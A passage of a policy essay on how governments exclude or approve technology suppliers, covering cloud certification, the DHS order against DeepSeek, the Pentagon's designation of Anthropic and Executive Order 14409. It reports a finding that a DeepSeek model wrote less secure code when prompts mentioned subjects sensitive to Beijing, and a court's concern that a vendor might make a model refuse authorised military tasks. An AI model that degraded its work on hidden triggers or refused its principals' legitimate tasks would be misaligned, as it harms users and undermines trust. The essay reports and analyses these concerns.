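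Korea has been moving away from uniform separation. In September 2025 the intelligence service published a framework that sorts government information into classified, sensitive and open, with lighter network restrictions for the less sensitive grades. In November 2025 Korea also promised the United States that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. Applying the three grades to cloud certificates would open more of the market than the low tier does, while still letting officials require separate servers for classified information.

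### European protection from foreign law

European governments have tried to deal with a different risk, that a foreign state could order a provider to hand over data. France's cybersecurity agency launched a cloud certificate called SecNumCloud in 2016 and added protection from non-European law in 2022. To be certified, a provider must have its head office in the EU and store and process customers' data there. Non-EU shareholders may own no more than 24 percent of it individually and 39 percent together. A 2024 French law requires state bodies that put especially sensitive data in a commercial cloud to protect it from access by non-EU authorities.

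France wanted similar conditions in the EU Cybersecurity Certification Scheme for Cloud Services (EUCS), which the EU's cybersecurity agency was drafting. Propp describes a draft that leaked in May 2023. Its top level, for especially sensitive data, required providers to have their global headquarters in the EU and be free of foreign control. The level below required them to offer at least one option that kept all data in the EU. The Netherlands led the opposition, and a March 2024 draft dropped the ownership and headquarters conditions. Providers would only have to disclose where they kept data and which countries' laws applied to them.

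| Scheme | Where data must stay | Limits on foreign ownership |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Restricted only at the high level | None in the standard baselines |
| CSAP | Korea | None |
| SecNumCloud since 2022 | EU | 24 percent for one non-EU owner, 39 percent for all |
| EUCS draft, May 2023, top level | EU, with limited exceptions | EU headquarters, no foreign control |
| EUCS draft, March 2024 | Provider discloses location | None |

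Member states had still not agreed on EUCS in January 2026, when the Commission proposed revising the Cybersecurity Act. The proposal addressed foreign influence through rules on high-risk suppliers. The Commission has also tried a milder method in its own purchasing, using a framework published in October 2025 to score cloud bids partly on their protection from foreign control. Earlier that year, it had announced plans for a law on cloud and AI that would secure European capacity for a narrow set of highly critical uses.

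Europeans have good reason to worry about American providers. In 2013 US prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft fought the order up to the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. Since 2008, separate surveillance powers have allowed US intelligence agencies to obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down an agreement on data transfers to the US because these powers left Europeans without adequate protection. A lower EU court upheld the replacement agreement in 2025.

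A security test cannot detect the risk that a foreign government will order a cloud provider to hand over data, because the provider would be obeying the law and using its normal access. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent, though he said it had not happened. Encryption helps only if the customer alone holds the keys, but most cloud software has to decrypt data to work on it.

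A foreign government can also cut off a service. The prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft says it did not stop serving the court. A European ministry could reasonably not want its email to depend on another government's foreign policy. The US government reasons in a similar way when it restricts who may maintain its own systems.

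These arguments support rules about who controls the provider, but they give little support to the weaker requirement to keep data in Europe. The CLOUD Act applies wherever the data is stored, so an American provider with servers in Frankfurt would still have to comply with a US order for data. Keeping the data in Europe therefore adds cost without protecting it from such orders.

Ownership limits are more relevant but imprecise. Propp points out that US courts can also have jurisdiction over European companies that do business in the United States. The French provider OVH, which has SecNumCloud certification, has acknowledged that its US affiliate would comply with lawful requests, possibly including requests for data stored elsewhere. Yet a provider that is 30 percent owned by a passive American shareholder fails the French test, even if that shareholder could never see a customer's file.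 Still, officials can easily check a fixed limit, and firms can't argue about it.

A more direct test would be based on who can access the data, who holds the keys, and whether the service could keep running if a foreign partner withdrew. American technology can already enter the French market under local control. S3NS, which runs Google's cloud software and is controlled by the French defence group Thales, received SecNumCloud certification in December 2025. Google has to work through a local firm, as foreign Wi-Fi makers had to in China in 2003, but here local control serves a security purpose because the data is held by a company Google does not control.

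Much then depends on how much data the rules cover. The top level of the 2023 EUCS draft included medical secrets and companies' trade secrets as well as defence and diplomacy, and Propp expected the high levels to become mandatory for many private operators of essential services. US trade associations called the conditions "almost certainly inconsistent" with WTO commitments, but their members stood to lose business, and there is little case law on cloud services. Excluding providers under another state's command is defensible for military plans or a foreign ministry's email, because no security test gives the same protection. Letting customers hold their own encryption keys and requiring providers to disclose which laws apply to them would often be enough for a hospital's appointment system or a small firm's accounts, and extending the exclusion to such data would mainly benefit European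 providers.

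## Notice, reasons and appeal

When a rule sets a fixed ownership limit, as France's does for cloud providers, an excluded firm can see why it failed and check the officials' calculation. Most lists of risky suppliers rest on a judgement, which a firm can contest only if it knows what the officials believed and why. Officials are also less likely to act on a guess, or on a motive they could not admit, if they must give written reasons that someone else will check.

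### What a supplier needs in order to object

Suppose the alarm ministry removes a foreign maker from its list. Notice means the ministry tells the maker about the removal and names the criterion it failed, preferably before shops have to take its alarms off the shelves. Access to evidence means the maker can read the laboratory's record, which might show that one sample took 97 seconds to sound. A chance to answer lets the maker point out that the technicians used too little gas. Independent review puts the dispute before someone who did not make the decision, such as a judge. A route back onto the list lets the maker fit a better sensor and apply again.

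A maker told only that its alarm was "unreliable" could not have raised the point about the gas. WTO rules require a complaints procedure for product tests, but they barely cover judgements about who might give orders to a supplier.

Those judgements need checking because dangerous suppliers are rare. Suppose officials review 1,000 suppliers, 10 of which would obey a hostile state. They catch 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 2 percent of the others, or about 20 firms, so most of the 29 firms on the list are harmless. If appeals clear 15 of the 20 harmless firms and mistakenly clear one dangerous one, 13 firms remain on the list, 8 of them dangerous.

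Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm the cleared supplier could do. Advance notice also gives a hostile supplier time to copy data or hide its traces. An authority can reduce this danger by suspending purchases at once and hearing the supplier soon afterwards.

### Ralls and the right to see unclassified evidence

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, both executives of the Chinese machinery maker Sany. In 2012 it paid $6 million for four small companies that planned wind farms in Oregon, in and near airspace that the US Navy used for training, and it meant to install Sany turbines there. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases, ordered Ralls to stop construction. President Obama then ordered it to sell the companies within 90 days.

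The president cited "credible evidence" that Ralls might threaten national security, but the government did not show Ralls any of it. Ralls said foreign-made turbines already stood nearby. Since it did not know whether the government objected to the site, the turbines or the owners, it could not tell which changes to offer.

The law barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but in July 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that they could still review how he had reached it. The judges reasoned that Ralls owned property under state law and that the Constitution forbids the government to take property without due process. The government argued that Ralls could have sought clearance before buying and had in any case made its arguments to CFIUS. The judges answered that Ralls had not given up its rights by buying first, and that it couldn't rebut concerns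 it had never been told about.

The court held that the government had to tell Ralls of the decision, give it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. It did not require disclosure of classified evidence or rule on whether the wind farms were dangerous. Ralls and the government settled in 2015.

The ruling helps suppliers less than it helps owners, because a firm that merely hopes to win government contracts has no property right in them. US courts have sometimes required notice, however, when officials call a firm dishonest and bar it from contracts.

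### Xiaomi and thin evidence

In January 2021 the US defence department put Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, on a list of "Communist Chinese military companies". An executive order barred Americans from investing in companies on the list, and Xiaomi's market value fell by about $10 billion. In March Judge Rudolph Contreras suspended the designation.

The judge could do this because the department had to give reasons. It relied mainly on two facts: Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence, and an award its founder, Lei Jun, had received from a Chinese ministry. Contreras noted that both technologies were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the award since 2004. The law covered companies "affiliated with" the Chinese military or a ministry. He took this to mean under its effective control, and neither fact showed that. He also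 doubted that the matter was urgent, because the department had not used the power for about two decades. In May the department agreed to drop the listing.

Congress later passed a law with a broader definition of which companies could be listed, and in 2025 another judge upheld the drone maker DJI's place on the list that replaced the old one. He rejected some of the department's reasons but accepted others as sufficient under the broader definition, including the military uses of DJI's technology.

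### The 2018 law on government suppliers

The US government can exclude risky suppliers from its own purchases of information technology under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the act created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which takes reports about such suppliers from inside and outside government and recommends exclusions. The Department of Homeland Security can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the defence department for the military, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies.

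The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* and the council's rules, which FindLaw reproduces, give a supplier some of each protection.

| Protection | What the supplier gets | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Word of the council's recommendation, and later of the order | Only for suppliers that the government names |
| Evidence | The criteria, and the information behind the decision | Only as far as security and law enforcement allow |
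| Answer | 30 days to respond to the recommendation | The supplier may not know what officials withheld |
| Independent review | A petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice of the order | Only the judges see classified evidence |
| Route back | A government review of the order at least once a year | Officials may cancel the order but need not |

The court must strike down an order that lacks substantial support in the evidence, or that is arbitrary or unconstitutional. The law does not authorise an order based solely on foreign ownership. These rights matter especially to foreign firms, because a company with no property or presence in the United States generally cannot invoke the Constitution and must rely on the act. Ralls could invoke the Constitution because it owned property there.

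Intelligence officials issued the first order under the act against Acronis, a software company based in Switzerland. The order took effect on 11 July 2025 but was not published until 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025).

### The DeepSeek order

DHS used the act against DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 is dated 24 July 2026 and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 20 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), civilian agencies had to immediately stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates. They also had to remove the ones they already had, along with other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", or seek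 an exception. The order does not cover national security systems.

The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. South Korea had restricted it on government computers in February 2025. China has not joined the WTO's procurement agreement, so it could not challenge the US order under that agreement.

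DHS gave four main reasons, and outsiders can check most of them. The reasons apply differently to DeepSeek's own service than to a copy of the model that an agency or its contractor runs on its own servers.

| Concern that DHS stated | What an outsider can check | Applies to a copy on US servers? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the state has wide access to company systems | DeepSeek's privacy policy and Chinese law | No |
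| Opening an account hands over personal information and may let DeepSeek track the user | The privacy policy and the data the service collects | No |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | The published analysis by the security firm NowSecure, which others can repeat | No |
| The models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" | The model files, though hidden behaviour is hard to rule out | Yes |

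The first three concerns are good reasons to keep civil servants off DeepSeek's website and app, because a prompt typed there could contain government data that DeepSeek could be required to hand over. These reasons hold even if no breach has occurred, and EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) notes that the public order reports none.

The ban on other companies' products rests almost entirely on the fourth concern. Suppose an American firm downloads a DeepSeek model, adapts it to search legal documents and runs it on servers in Virginia. Its customers' prompts never reach China, yet agencies must remove the product. DHS wrote only that the models "may" contain malware, although stronger evidence of a different problem was available. The security firm CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that a DeepSeek model wrote insecure code more often when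 a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, such as Tibet. Others can repeat that test, and DeepSeek could try to respond to it. The finding would be a stronger reason to ban the model for writing software than for searching documents.

The phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" is also unclear. It plainly covers the document search tool, but it might also cover a program that contains no AI if its programmers used DeepSeek to write some of the code. A buyer could hardly detect that use.

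When a government states its reasons, outsiders can also check whether it applies them consistently. Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, observed that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models too, and that DeepSeek was the only Chinese model in the order. Moonshot AI and Alibaba make Chinese open-weight models that worry US security officials as well. Any company that stores prompts in China raises the same concern, so the stated reasons do not explain why DHS named only DeepSeek. The council may have started with the best-known company.

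In September, US security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. The DeepSeek order does not cite the accusation. Excluding a company for distillation would do more to protect American AI companies than to protect government data, so leaving it out makes the order easier to defend as a security measure.

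### Exceptions that closed before publication

Agencies had 60 days after the order was issued to request an exception. If the count began on 24 July, the period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared. The starting date is uncertain because Johnson reported that a letter from the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, excluded DeepSeek on 26 June. EconoTimes found no explanation in the public order for the difference between the two dates.

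To get an exception, an agency must show a "compelling justification", such as harm to work critical to its mission. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides whether to grant it. Agencies presumably received the order long before the public did, so the late notice hurt them less than their suppliers. The firm in Virginia could not apply for an exception itself. It would have had to persuade an agency to apply, and if it first heard of the order in October, it was too late. The act doesn't require the government to notify the firm either, because the order does not name it. It is unclear whether such a firm could go to court.

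DHS may have wanted agencies to remove the software before revealing that some of them used it. That could justify delaying publication, but DHS could have started the exception period at publication, for suppliers as well as agencies, with little downside. EconoTimes adds that the public documents do not estimate the cost of removal or show whether any agency asked for an exception. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much DeepSeek software agencies used or what the ban is costing them.

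China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade. Her objection applies more to the ban on third-party products than to the ban on DeepSeek's own service, for which DHS gave specific reasons that she did not dispute. DHS must review the order within a year and then annually, but it has set no conditions for removing DeepSeek from the list. The company could move its servers out of China, fix its app and open its model to testing without knowing whether that would be enough.

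### The designation of Anthropic

The same 2018 law lets an agency exclude a supplier without going through the council. In 2026 the defence department used this power against Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, and the two later disagreed over how the department could use Claude. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. According to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*, officials thought the restrictions unnecessary because laws or military policies already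 covered them. Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and xAI accepted the department's terms.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree, and it did not. President Trump then told every federal agency, in a social media post, to stop using the company's technology. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) records that Hegseth forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) point out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man cited a law.

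Under Hegseth's post, a company that made boots for the army could not have used Claude to answer customers' emails. The formal designations that followed restrict only the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it in work for the department. The department had to name a legal power for them, so they could cover only what that power allowed.

According to the company's court brief, Anthropic (2026), the department's determination, which gave its formal reasons, was dated 3 March but did not reach Anthropic until 19 March. In April the company asked the department to withdraw the designation. Miller (2026), in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, reported that the department upheld it in early June and that Anthropic complained that it was told late.

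The department had relied on two laws with different routes to court, as Mayer Brown (2026) explained, so Anthropic had to sue twice.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Military procurement law (10 U.S.C. 3252) | Judge Rita Lin suspended the designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | 2018 supply chain law (41 U.S.C. 4713) | The judges refused to suspend the designation but sped up the case |
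| August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Military procurement law | Lin ruled the designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 2018 supply chain law | The judges upheld the designation, 2 to 1 |

Lin found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticising the department's contract position in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning punishment for constitutionally protected speech (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). She also held that the department had not shown that a company's insistence on usage limits might lead to sabotage. In her August ruling, she called the designation "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

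The D.C. Circuit's majority thought the fear of sabotage was reasonable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing tasks that the department considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In April the court was also not persuaded by Anthropic's free speech argument, because the company had not shown that the case was chilling its speech, according to MeriTalk.

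The majority's concern resembles the concern about telecom equipment, which a supplier can alter through updates after it passes a test. A commander could also be in serious trouble if a model refused an order during an operation, whatever the company's motive.

Anthropic can answer that a firm planning secret sabotage would have little reason to spell out its limits in contract talks. The department could also have let the contract lapse and bought from OpenAI or xAI. That would not have removed Claude from systems that contractors build for the military, so there is a case for a ban that covers some contractors. But a ban limited to systems used in operations would have addressed the stated fear, since a contractor that uses Claude to draft a maintenance manual poses little danger of sabotage. The department might reply that such a limit is hard to enforce.

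Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic has such ties, so the case is not protectionist in the sense of burdening foreign suppliers. It shows that a criterion as broad as "supply chain risk" can also be applied to a domestic firm in a dispute over terms, which benefits domestic rivals that agreed to them. Anthropic could presumably have ended the dispute by accepting the Defense Department's terms, so the list gives the department bargaining power, whether or not it intended that.

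After the September ruling, the designation under the 2018 law remained in force. Lin's ruling against the one under the military procurement law also stood. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the D.C. Circuit delayed the formal effect of its decision.

### Evidence that governments keep secret

Governments withhold evidence about suppliers for good reasons. Suppose an informant in a foreign ministry reports that a company's director meets intelligence officers every month. If only six people know of the meetings, showing the report to the company could get the informant killed. Disclosing an intercepted message can reveal which channel the government is reading, and the other side will stop using it.

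Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to catch. The informant may have confused two companies with similar names, and the accused company is the most likely to notice. If its lawyers can't see the report, the judge hears only the government's account of it.

The 2018 law relies on closed review, in which the D.C. Circuit's judges read the classified evidence without the supplier or its lawyers present. This is better than no review, because a judge can see whether the file contains any evidence, and Xiaomi's case shows that it may contain little. But a judge who knows nothing about the company can't easily spot a false detail in a convincing report.

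An unclassified summary lets the company respond to the allegations against it. In the invented case, the government could state that it had information about regular contact between the director and foreign intelligence officers in 2025. That would not identify the informant, and the director might prove that he was in hospital for most of the year. The summary has to be specific, because a statement that the company "has ties to a foreign government" would give him no particular claim to disprove.

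The government can go further by giving the full evidence to a security-cleared lawyer, who argues for the company but may not tell it what the evidence says. Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, in deportation cases since the late 1990s and in some civil cases since 2013. After reading the evidence, they usually can't ask the client about it. The lawyer in the invented case could attack the report's logic but might never learn about the hospital, so this approach works best when the company also gets a summary.

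US law already combines these remedies for people the government wants to deport as terrorists. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes a special court in which a judge considers the government's application in secret. The law provides for written summaries of classified evidence, and for cleared lawyers to represent permanent residents when the government can't supply a summary. A permanent resident who is denied a summary also gets an automatic appeal under *8 USC 1535*. A person facing deportation has more at stake than a software company, but the arrangement shows that the government can share secret evidence with a lawyer without giving it to the accused.

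The EU's highest court has also let judges give less weight to evidence that an authority refuses to disclose. In 2013 it ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because he was on a United Nations terrorism list. The judges required solid factual support for at least one of the stated reasons, and found each one too vague or unproven. This approach encourages officials to disclose what they safely can, but it may force a government to choose between losing a case and exposing a source.

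For supplier lists, Congress could require officials to summarize any evidence they withhold and let lawyers with security clearances read the rest. Giving those lawyers access would require changing the law, which now lets only the judges see classified material. The change would matter little for the ban on DeepSeek's own service, which the public reasons support. It could matter a great deal for the ban on products built from DeepSeek's models, because DHS may or may not have stronger evidence than it published.

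## Approval lists for AI systems in 2026

The DeepSeek order and the Anthropic designation exclude suppliers by name. Other government AI schemes require a company, a model or even a customer to be cleared first. China requires clearance before a company offers the public a chatbot. The EU checks certain uses of AI, while the United States has concentrated on its own purchases and on the most powerful models.

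| Scheme | What it controls | Who decides | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review of covered frontier models | Formally nothing; the government sees a model early | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | Cyber capabilities above a classified threshold |
| US trusted partners | Use of a restricted model before its general release | The developer and the government | Unpublished |
| US vendor contracts and testing platform | Sales to federal agencies | The General Services Administration (GSA) and the buying agency | Price, security, contract terms, "unbiased AI" |
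| Chinese registration | Generative AI services for the public | Cyberspace Administration of China | Mainly the content of answers and training data |
| EU conformity assessment | AI for high-risk uses | Usually the maker; an outside assessor for some products | Data quality, accuracy, human oversight, security |

### Executive Order 14409

Some AI models can find software flaws that attackers could exploit and defenders could repair. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, is meant to give defenders a head start. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) describes a four-step review.

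1. **Benchmark.** Officials develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set the threshold that matters.
2. **Designation.** The NSA's director consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. **Government access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government choose organisations that get the model next, before everyone else, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

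The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners' period can last before public release. A developer that follows every step could therefore wait much longer than a month before it sells to ordinary customers.

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that disputes a designation cannot appeal under the order. Developers can ask whether a model is covered, but Tillipman notes in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (2026) that the NSA's director does not have to wait for them to ask.

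The government was already testing models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the standards agency NIST. Since 2024, CAISI and its predecessor had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic under publicly announced agreements. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Tillipman cites a Wall Street Journal report that, a week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order. There is good reason to involve the NSA, which knows more about cyber attacks than a standards office does. But the decision about which models count moved from an agency that normally publishes its standards to one that normally keeps its work secret.

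### The June directive and the vetted partners

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and the cybersecurity model Mythos 5. Kerry (2026) writes in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the government told the company to deny foreign nationals access. This covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic withdrew the models from the public altogether, presumably because it couldn't check every user's citizenship.

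On 26 June the department cleared Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to a small set of approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The same day OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. OpenAI said it didn't want such vetting to become the normal way of releasing models.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic showed other developers what "voluntary" meant. That may explain some of OpenAI's behaviour, but probably not all of it. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with officials on its next model's release since before Anthropic withdrew its models (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

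The restrictions on OpenAI lasted only weeks. Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, reports that GPT-5.6 launched publicly on 9 July and that Anthropic's models returned after security work. Google gave selected users early access to a cyber model.

Approval lists for AI systems name approved customers and restrict exports, whereas most approval lists restrict imports. They can still put foreign firms that use these systems at a disadvantage. Suppose a firm in Denver and a firm in Copenhagen both sell software security checks, but only the Denver firm is on the list. If approved customers get each new model two months before everyone else, and a better model appears every four months, the Copenhagen firm works with older tools half the time. The disadvantage from a single 13-day delay, as with GPT-5.6, is small.

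Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. The June directive applied to Danish hospitals, which mostly want to defend themselves, but its wording did not stop American criminals from using the models. Vetting each customer, wherever it is based, would keep out attackers with less harm to allies, and the partner lists of 26 June were a step towards this. Officials could reply that they can check American organisations faster and prosecute them more easily if they leak a model. That would justify giving American organisations access a few weeks earlier, but not making allied firms wait with every release.

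Neither the Commerce Department nor the companies seem to have published the partner lists, so outsiders can't tell how many foreign organisations were on them. Kerry, a former acting commerce secretary, reports that foreign diplomats had already complained about Project Glasswing, an earlier pre-release review of a Mythos model, because it was initially open only to US participants.

Kerry objects mainly that the directive undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI abroad. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called the directive "another wake-up call" for Europe. Kerry also counts about 135 government-funded projects in 46 countries to build domestic AI, though many must have begun before the directive for other reasons. If foreign buyers turn to other suppliers, the restriction will help foreign AI makers at the expense of American ones. WTO rules offer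 those buyers little help, because the agreement on services mainly protects foreign sellers and contains little about governments stopping their own firms from selling abroad.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review with the companies. They met the deadline, and on 4 August the White House went over the resulting framework at a meeting with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the companies had been able to propose changes to a draft, but could not scan or photograph the final version. The White House had still not published the framework as of 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and no release has been reported since.

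Outsiders know about Trump's AI framework only from people at the meetings. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that a covered model must be closed, meaning that users cannot download it, and must combine state-of-the-art capabilities with national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials would keep the models they receive in high-security environments and log who uses them. Outsiders do not know which organisations can be trusted partners, or whether a foreign government could be one.

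The government has stronger reasons to keep its tests secret than to withhold the framework. The order classifies the benchmarking process, and Tillipman agrees that the tests should stay confidential, because developers could train their models to pass any test they had seen. A published threshold might also tempt a developer to keep a model's score just below it. But the order does not classify the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that an official, asked about this, said the White House would not "broadcast" material to everyone merely because it was unclassified. That is a weak reason, because the timetable, the confidentiality terms and the rules for choosing partners would hardly help an attacker.

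Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a 9 September letter in which 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories range from the free-market Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They argue that sharing the rules only with the largest companies disadvantages smaller and open-source developers and could lead to regulatory capture, but accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions.

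Smaller firms face a practical problem. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer for a review they know too little about. A company that doesn't know the terms can't plan its security, staff and launch date around them, and may learn of them only when officials call. However, Axios's sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and a firm whose models never reach the threshold avoids a review.

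The exemption for open models further complicates the charge of favouritism. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the exemption covers many of the foreign developers that compete with American ones. The review, as reported, therefore applies mainly to large American companies with closed models. That is the opposite of protectionism, unless passing the review becomes an advantage, in which case open developers would lose out because the framework gives them no way to earn it.

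### Approved vendors and "unbiased AI"

That advantage is most likely to arise in federal purchasing. In August 2025, GSA added Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts, from which agencies can order without running a full tender. It also opened USAi, a platform where officials can try models from several companies before buying. Anthropic and OpenAI charged agencies $1 for a year's access, and Google charged less. Other suppliers can still compete for separate contracts, but a small or foreign firm would struggle to match those prices.

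GSA removed Anthropic from the schedule and the platform in February 2026, on the day President Trump told agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic's place on this list therefore depended on its relations with the government as well as on its products.

The government has also added a criterion that has little to do with safety. A July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. Defenders can fairly say that a government may choose what it buys and that officials need accurate answers. But people disagree far more about what counts as neutral than about whether a carbon monoxide alarm sounds in time.

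Agencies are already enforcing these principles through contracts. Tillipman describes a Department of Energy letter that makes compliance "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and applies the terms to subcontractors at every level. The word matters because a contractor that makes a false statement about a material term can owe three times the government's losses.

The principles apply to both American and foreign vendors, though a foreign vendor that must also satisfy rules on bias at home might need a separate version for US agencies. Other purchasing rules openly favour domestic suppliers. In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to maximise their use of American-made AI, and in March 2026 GSA proposed contract terms that would allow only American AI systems. These are industrial policies, and we can judge them without deciding whether a foreign model is dangerous.

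### From voluntary review to requirement

Tillipman, who specialises in government procurement law, argues that purchasing could make the NSA review compulsory without any licence. She describes three routes.

1. **Congress.** A law could require agencies to buy only reviewed models. Her precedent is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which made agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Other buyers began asking for the same documents, and vendors found it cheaper to build one accessible product than two.
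2. **The executive branch.** A president issues an order, the budget office turns it into instructions, and agencies write these into purchasing rules and contracts. The "unbiased AI" principles took this route, and FedRAMP began as guidance of this kind before Congress made it law.
3. **Individual contracts.** An official could give bidders credit for taking part in the review, or a main contractor could demand it from its suppliers. This needs no new law or general rule, so outsiders would see it only in scattered tenders.

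The third route can begin as a small preference. Suppose an agency gives up to 60 points for quality and 40 for price, and calculates the price score as 40 times the lowest price divided by the bidder's price. Two companies offer equally good models, but only one has been through the review, so it scores 55 for quality and the other scores 50. If the unreviewed company bids $10 million, it gets 90 points, and the reviewed company can still win with a bid of $11.4 million. A company that loses several contracts this way will probably volunteer for the review, and once every serious bidder has done so, officials can make it a minimum condition without much protest.

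Companies that never sell to the government could face the same demand. If a contractor's document software runs on a Canadian company's model, the contractor may insist on the review to protect its own bid. The Canadian company would then have to give a US intelligence agency access to an unreleased model, which its own government or customers might not like.

Defenders of the order can point to its express ban on a licensing requirement and to the negotiations that shaped it. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony after technology leaders objected, and the version President Trump signed twelve days later cut government access from 90 days to 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right", and Anthropic called it an important step. Defenders can add that agencies can't test such models themselves, so some central office has to, and that hospitals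 and banks are safer if they can fix their software before attackers get the same tools.

Tillipman accepts the need for central testing. She discounts the companies' praise because they wanted federal contracts and had just watched the government punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. A better objection to her argument is that it is a forecast. FedRAMP took 11 years to go from guidance to statute, and nobody has yet reported a tender that requires the NSA review. But the government can also compel developers by means other than purchasing. In the June directive, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market within days, and the order's ban on licensing covers only the order's section on frontier models.

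The companies may also write some of the standards. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The White House announced no means of enforcement (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Days later it set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

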